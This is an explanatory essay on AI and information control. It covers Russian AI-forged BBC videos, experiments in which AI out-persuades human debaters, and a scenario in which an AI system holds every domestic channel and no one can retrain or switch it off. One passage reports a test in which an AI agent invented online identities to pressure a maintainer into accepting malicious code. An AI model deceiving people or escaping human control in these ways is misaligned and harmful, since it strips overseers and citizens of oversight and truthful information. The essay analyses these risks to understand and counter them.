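From 1941, British propagandists in England ran a forged German radio station called Gustav Siegfried Eins, whose speaker posed as a loyal German officer and raged at corrupt Nazi officials. They needed a transmitter, a native speaker with a convincing manner and a frequency that Germans might come across.

A forged video needs far less. In April 2025 a clip made to look like a BBC News report claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, was seeking asylum to escape from her husband. The BBC told Full Fact that it had not made the clip (*Fake BBC report claims Ukraine’s first lady tried to escape abroad*, 2025). Full Fact's *‘BBC’ report about a supposed $53m payment to Ukrainian general is fake* covers another clip, which claimed that President Zelenskyy had paid a rival to leave the country. A third, described in AAP FactCheck's *Elaborate Prince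 Harry disinfo push aims for mass media confusion*, put BBC-style text over footage of the prince with an injured Ukrainian boy and blamed the boy's injuries on a drunken mother instead of the war.

Researchers attribute many such clips to a Russian campaign called Operation Overload or Matryoshka. *Operation Overload*, a report by the Finnish disinformation research firm CheckFirst, counts nearly 600 pieces of fake content since September 2024 and more than 700 emails urging journalists and fact-checkers to look at them. The quality varies. A reporter at the technology site 404 Media received more than 40 such messages in six months, including a video with a BBC watermark and Russian captions. Other fakes are harder to spot because the forgers used AI to clone the voices of real professors and make them seem to urge Ukraine to give up land, according to The Insider's *Fake AI versions of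 world-renowned academics are spreading claims*.

A Bellingcat investigator told the Canadian news outlet CP24 (2026) that the videos often appear first on Russian-language Telegram channels and later in English on X. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that 13 TikTok accounts collected 3 million views before TikTok acted. Views are weak evidence that people watched the videos, let alone believed them. In AAP FactCheck's *Russian fake news content targeting Ukraine president's wife spreads online*, CheckFirst's co-founder Amaury Lesplingart says that automated traffic inflates the counts. The emails may also draw attention to the fakes, since every article that debunks a fake publicises it.

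These fakes are also useful to the Russian government at home. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024), the first report in the series, found that they started on Russian social media and spread through Russian websites, including state outlets. A Russian viewer may believe that the BBC itself has turned against Ukraine. If she later learns that the clip was fake, she may trust the next real BBC clip less. Either outcome helps a ruler who can't silence the BBC. Germany similarly spoiled the V sign in 1941 by using it when it could not wipe it out. The evidence covers how many fakes circulated, but not whether Russians came to trust the BBC less.

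Investigators have also begun to identify the forgers. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* cites leaked documents linking a fake news video with millions of views to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. AI also helps detect forgeries. Debunk.org, an organisation on the forgers' mailing list, ran the contents of 339 emails through AI forensic tools, and *AI-powered Propaganda Operation “Overload”* reports that over half of the visual material was altered or AI-generated. Such tools help fact-checkers who have the original file and an open internet, but a viewer whose government blocks the BBC's website can't check whether the BBC published the story.

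### Persuasion in experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The researchers measured each effect against a chat about a neutral subject.

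The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
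| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which partners had made things up.

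These results fit earlier experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews work in which facts mattered more than tailoring a message to the reader, although one 2024 study found that tailoring helped. If facts matter more, a chatbot that quickly produces plausible claims would help a ruler more than a file on each citizen's personality.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that supported this research, also tests what AI agents do unsupervised. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a hacking test, run with safeguards switched off, in which an agent invented online identities to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code,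 but the maintainer refused.

Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers had registered their plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, which probably matters little because the drop is so large.

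Participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk about politics with a stranger, whereas people who distrust a state chatbot might close it after one reply. The experiments also didn't test persuasion by friends, who passed samizdat to one another. A friend who risks prison to lend someone a typescript gives them a reason to believe it that a chatbot cannot give.

The same ability could help a ruler's opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might let small groups compete with rich ones, and they cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. They also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to converse with voters. They did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last, which matters because a state chatbot could talk to the same person every day.

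## Outside and hand-copied channels if AI held every domestic channel

People have run every information monopoly from occupied Europe to present-day China. Leaders died, censors missed things, and officials listened to foreign radio themselves. Suppose instead that an AI system runs or filters all of a country's domestic channels. It writes the news, reads every message before delivering it, answers every question people ask a chatbot, and can alter or drop anything. Nobody in the country can overrule it, retrain it or switch it off. The AI system is then the ruler as far as information goes, even if a president still signs the laws.

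No country has AI in control of every domestic channel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how one could come close to this without a coup. Companies, governments and individuals would each hand more work to AI because it was cheaper, faster or more patient than people. Eventually most people might get their news, entertainment, advice and some of their friendships from AI systems. Because that scenario involves many systems with no common plan, a story that one of them suppressed might still reach people through another, which could not happen if a single system controlled every channel.

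A monopoly could also begin with a deliberate seizure of power. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to take over a state. Such a group would still control the AI, at least at first. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled halfway, the system would still need people to run some of its channels, and those people could leak information.

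Writers on AI control of domestic channels say little about foreign radio or typewriters, so the best guide is the history of information monopolies run by people. How well that history applies depends on how much of the world is still free.

### Free states beyond the border

If only one country were under such a system, foreign stations could broadcast to it from beyond the reach of its police, as the BBC did to occupied Europe. The stations would still depend on the governments that funded them. Washington and Seoul chose to end most of their broadcasts to North Korea within months of each other. An AI system could bargain with such governments to end broadcasts, as states already do, and could also talk to millions of their voters individually. In experiments, AI's effect on people's opinions faded over the following months, but a temporary effect could be enough if it coincided with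 a parliament's vote on a broadcaster's budget.

AI could make jamming more thorough by finding a station's new frequency within seconds of a change. If this raised the share of time that jammers blocked each frequency from 90 to 99 percent, a listener who tried ten frequencies would have about a 10 percent chance of finding a clear one (1 − 0.99¹⁰), down from 65 percent. Like the Soviet example, this calculation assumes that each frequency is blocked independently of the others. Jammers would still need sites and electricity, and local ones would still reach only about 30 kilometres, so people in villages would probably hear more than people in cities. People can build a simple receiver from wire and salvaged parts, and headphones keep the sound away from any microphone in the room.

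A visible response would be much more dangerous than in the past. When Warsaw families flashed their lights in 1982, the police could see them but had too many windows to investigate. Before the programme ended, cameras and electricity meters linked to an AI system could list every flat that replied. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI supports authoritarian practices, notes that AI dramatically cuts the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Families could then rely only on their numbers for protection, which the first few to reply would not have. The system could also flash lights in empty flats until nobody could tell which flashes came from neighbours, spoiling the sign as the Germans spoiled the V.

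Foreign broadcasts also mattered because powerful people listened to them. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes last only if they solve the problem of succession. He adds that while free states exist, a regime has to expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Caplan thinks news of better conditions elsewhere helped to loosen such regimes when a new leader took over, as Khrushchev did after Stalin.

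An AI system could avoid this problem by reading foreign science and military news without showing any of it to a person. It might not need successors either, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could store a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Polish security officers heard Światło on the radio and passed on what he said, but if AI had replaced them, a foreign station would have reached nobody in the ministry.

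People could still flee to free neighbouring countries or send evidence there. An AI-run country might need foreign chips, fuel or loans, which foreign governments could withhold if they knew what was happening inside. The most useful channel might then be one that carried news out, as couriers took typescripts from Moscow to the West, even if few people at home heard it broadcast back.

### A few free places

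Suppose such a system holds the domestic channels of most of the world, and only an island state and two or three other small countries remain free. One strong shortwave transmitter can still reach a very large area, but its operators would lack some advantages that Western stations had. Soviet listeners got clear reception at dusk only because the jammers were to the east, and a ruler who also held the land to the west could put jammers there too. The free countries might also have only a handful of frequencies between them, like the stations that still broadcast to North Korea after the closures of 2025.

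Small free states would probably depend on trade with the territory they were broadcasting to. The ruler could then make a host government close a station by threatening to stop buying its exports, which would be cheaper than jamming the broadcasts.

The stations would also have little news from inside the monopoly. Radio Free Europe could tell Hungarians what other Hungarian towns were demanding in 1956 because its unit in Vienna picked up the insurgents' own transmitters. Radio Liberty drew on emigrants and typescripts. A station on an isolated island could describe life there, but might know nothing about a shooting in a listener's province. Like the man in Kazan, listeners could take comfort that someone outside knew they were there, without learning which of their neighbours objected to anything.

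A Soviet listener who doubted the BBC could turn to Deutsche Welle. If only one station were left, no rival newsroom could correct an error like the false report of Martin Šmíd's death, and a forger would need to imitate only that station.

Caplan's argument about comparison also works only if the free places look better. West Germany was visibly richer than East Germany, but a free, cut-off island might be poorer than a territory that AI had made rich, and its broadcasts might convince listeners that they were better off at home.

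### No free places

If no free place remained, there would be no outside channel. For this reason, Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger. In a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance, which he admitted involved guesswork, that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, but it is judging the risk of a regime that never ends. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a global government that had no rivals and used AI to preserve itself could last for an extremely long time.

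The nearest thing to an outside sender would then be books that people had hidden before the monopoly began. A ruler could rewrite every digital archive, but not a book hidden in a cellar. Such books could show readers that people had once lived differently, but they would contain no news of recent events, such as a shooting the week before.

Without foreign broadcasts, people's only news would be what they had seen themselves and what they copied by hand. Soviet samizdat did not have to rely on hand copying alone, because Radio Liberty read it on air to millions.

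The internet and encrypted messages would not help rebels much if AI held every domestic channel, though the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, points out that technology also gives rebels new tools like these. Encryption hides a message while it travels between two phones, but does not protect it on a phone that saves pictures of its own screen, as North Korean phones reportedly do.

### Copying by hand under surveillance

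Paper copies leave no trace on a network, but someone has to hand them over. In the samizdat example, each handover had a 1 percent chance of putting a copy in an informer's hands. Cameras and home devices would raise the risk even if informers became no more common, because a trustworthy recipient may have a listening device in the kitchen. If devices detected 4 percent of the handovers that didn't involve an informer, the combined risk would be about 5 percent per handover (1 − 0.99 × 0.96).

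The table shows the chance that no informer or device has detected a text, assuming each typing makes six copies and every recipient retypes it.

| Stage | Handovers so far | At 1% risk | At 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of first round | 6 | 94% | 74% |
| End of second round | 42 | 66% | 12% |
| Partway through third round | 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| End of third round | 258 | 7% | About 1 in 560,000 |

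If each handover carried a 1 percent risk of detection, a text would probably get through its second round unnoticed. At 5 percent, it would probably be detected by the end of that round, and its chance of remaining undetected after 100 handovers would be about one in 170.

A discovered copy could also be traced further back toward its source. In the earlier example, the KGB had to question people one by one and would trace a third-round copy to the editor one time in eight. If camera records of who met whom identified the supplier nine times in ten at each step, the ruler would reach the editor 73 percent of the time (0.9³).

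Copiers could reduce the risk by choosing where they met. If two friends exchanged a typescript in a wood, without phones, the risk would be back near 1 percent. But if they both left their phones at home on the same evenings, the system might detect the pattern.

A system that watched every exchange would raise many false alarms. If 1 in every 10,000 items people handed one another was a forbidden text, and the system wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would flag about 100 harmless exchanges for each forbidden text. Human police would have to investigate a hundred people to find one who was copying texts, but an AI system could keep watching all of them until it identified the copier, at little extra cost.

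Making the copies could be as hard as passing them on. A typewriter is noisy, and somebody has to supply ribbons and carbon paper. Writing by hand would be quieter but might produce only two copies at a time. A text would then keep spreading only if more than half of its recipients copied it, compared with more than one in six if each typing made six copies.

Precautions that kept a text in circulation would also keep its readers from learning how many others had seen it. In Moscow in 1968, readers of signed petitions could learn that people they knew objected. An AI ruler could match the names on a petition to addresses, jobs and relatives within seconds, so people would be much less likely to sign.

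### Demand for outside news under a comfortable monopoly

People would take such risks only if they wanted outside news. Kulveit and colleagues think a society that had handed most decisions to AI might seem to work well, with less crime, better public services and unlimited affection from AI companions. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes an America in which a few oligarchs shape what people know and believe while most people go along because they are getting rich.

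Some evidence suggests that AI-run domestic media could reduce demand for outside channels. Many Soviet listeners tuned in to foreign stations for music, which a capable AI system would supply at home, and fewer listened once Soviet journalism became livelier. Many of the Beijing students who were offered a free way around the firewall never activated it. If AI could also write the kind of drama each viewer likes best, foreign stations would have little to offer except news.

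But demand can change quickly, as it did in China when the censors blocked Instagram. People can also notice without foreign help when the domestic news misreports something they saw, as marchers on Národní Street could when officials counted only 17 injured. Kulveit and colleagues write that societies slowly develop cultural "antibodies", a wariness towards new kinds of manipulation, but they expect AI to change culture faster than these can form.

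Few people would probably look for outside news while life was comfortable. Staying on the air through those years would still help a station earn trust, as the BBC earned much of its trust by honestly reporting defeats years before the Normandy landings. Sponsors, however, are most likely to close a station when it has few listeners. In Kulveit and colleagues' more extreme scenario, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable. People would then want to know whether families in other towns were also going hungry, and might find that the station had closed years before.

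### Proof that a voice is real

Listeners who did find a station would have to decide whether it was genuine. British forgers impersonated one German officer in 1941, but an AI system could clone the voice of every announcer on every foreign station and broadcast on neighbouring frequencies all day. Even if the fakes fooled no one for long, listeners who heard two BBCs contradict each other might stop trusting both.

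A station could attach a digital signature to each bulletin, like those North Korean phones require before opening a file. Anyone who had the station's public key, a long number that need not be secret, could check that the bulletin came from whoever held the matching secret key and that nobody had changed it. But the calculation is far too long to do by hand, so the listener would need a computer that the ruler did not control, perhaps an old one that had never joined a network. She would also need the right key, and the system could circulate thousands of false ones. The most reliable copy might be in a book published before the monopoly.

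A station could use codes without computers by smuggling in booklets with a different number for each day and having the announcer read out the day's number. But a ruler who obtained one booklet could read out the same numbers. If each booklet had a 5 percent chance of reaching an informer or a camera, the code would have less than an even chance of staying secret once 14 were in circulation (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). Codes might therefore work for a small group waiting for orders, like the Italian brigades, but not for a whole country.

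Most listeners would have to judge a station by its record. A forger could build a good record too, but only by broadcasting true reports, including some that hurt the ruler. The fake station would therefore give listeners some of the news a real one would until it lied, for example by calling a strike so that cameras could record who walked out. A good record would be enough reason to believe routine news, but people would need stronger evidence before risking arrest over a broadcast.

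Forgery would also make it harder to get news out. Foreign journalists would have more reason to suspect a fake than the correspondent who refused Sakharov's essay had. An AI system could send foreign newsrooms thousands of invented appeals, each with a name, a photograph and plausible details, and then expose some of them to discredit the rest. Emigrants could vouch for texts, but only for those by the few authors they knew.

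Digital signatures could protect people with the skills and equipment to use them. Most people would have to rely on a friend's word, as samizdat readers did, and the friend could be an informer.

### Leverage over a ruler that needs no workers

Even if people heard the news, believed it and knew that their neighbours believed it too, the ruler might have no reason to care. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have roughly served their citizens' interests because they depended on citizens for taxes, work and soldiers. They compare a future AI-run state to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. If AI did the work, produced the revenue and guarded the streets, the ruler could ignore everyone with few consequences.

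In the factory example, each worker gained 1 from a successful strike and lost 9 from a failed one, so she had to be 90 percent sure that enough others would join. If machines could do most of the work, and a successful strike won only a tenth as much, she would have to be about 99 percent sure (9 ÷ 9.1). If machines could do all of it, a strike would win nothing and would not be worth the risk, however sure she was of the others. Words chalked on the wall would still let the workers know that they agreed, but knowing this would no longer help them win anything.

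Soldiers and guards have also limited what rulers could do, because they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. In November 1989 East German border guards opened the crossings to a crowd that had heard the news. Autonomous weapons would not have a soldier's reluctance to fire on a crowd that might include relatives. Kulveit and colleagues also think that a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government.

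Ordinary people may never have had much leverage over dictators. Caplan (2008), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated how far the threat of revolution restrains dictators. Mises held that they must comply with public opinion or lose power. North Korea's government executes people for selling films even though it needs their labour. But even an uncertain threat can restrain a ruler. Egyptian officials feared riots enough to shrink loaves of bread in secret, a caution that AI could remove.

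*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Police can threaten a dissident but not an autonomous program that breaks the law, and automation would also leave many citizens redundant and disaffected. Human dictators have reason to worry about this, but it offers less hope once an AI system is itself the ruler, unless that system has AI rivals. People who learned of a split between two such systems might be able to exploit it, much as Polish party members used the Światło scandal to press for Gomułka's release.

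AI also may not concentrate power in this way. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the possibility that AI radically concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

Before full automation, there would probably be years when machines did most of the work but people still repaired cables, ran power stations and installed chips. A few thousand technicians might then have more leverage than millions of other citizens. A group that small could learn one another's views face to face, without a foreign station, but the ruler could also watch them closely and pay them well. Slow, hidden sabotage of the kind Britain encouraged from 1942 would also remain possible, since people can take part without knowing who else is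 involved.

Even when people had no work left to withhold, shared knowledge could still help them help one another. Families who knew their neighbours were hungry could pool food, and people who knew the official history was false could keep a true one. As long as free states existed, their governments might also put pressure on the ruler on behalf of people who could no longer do so themselves.
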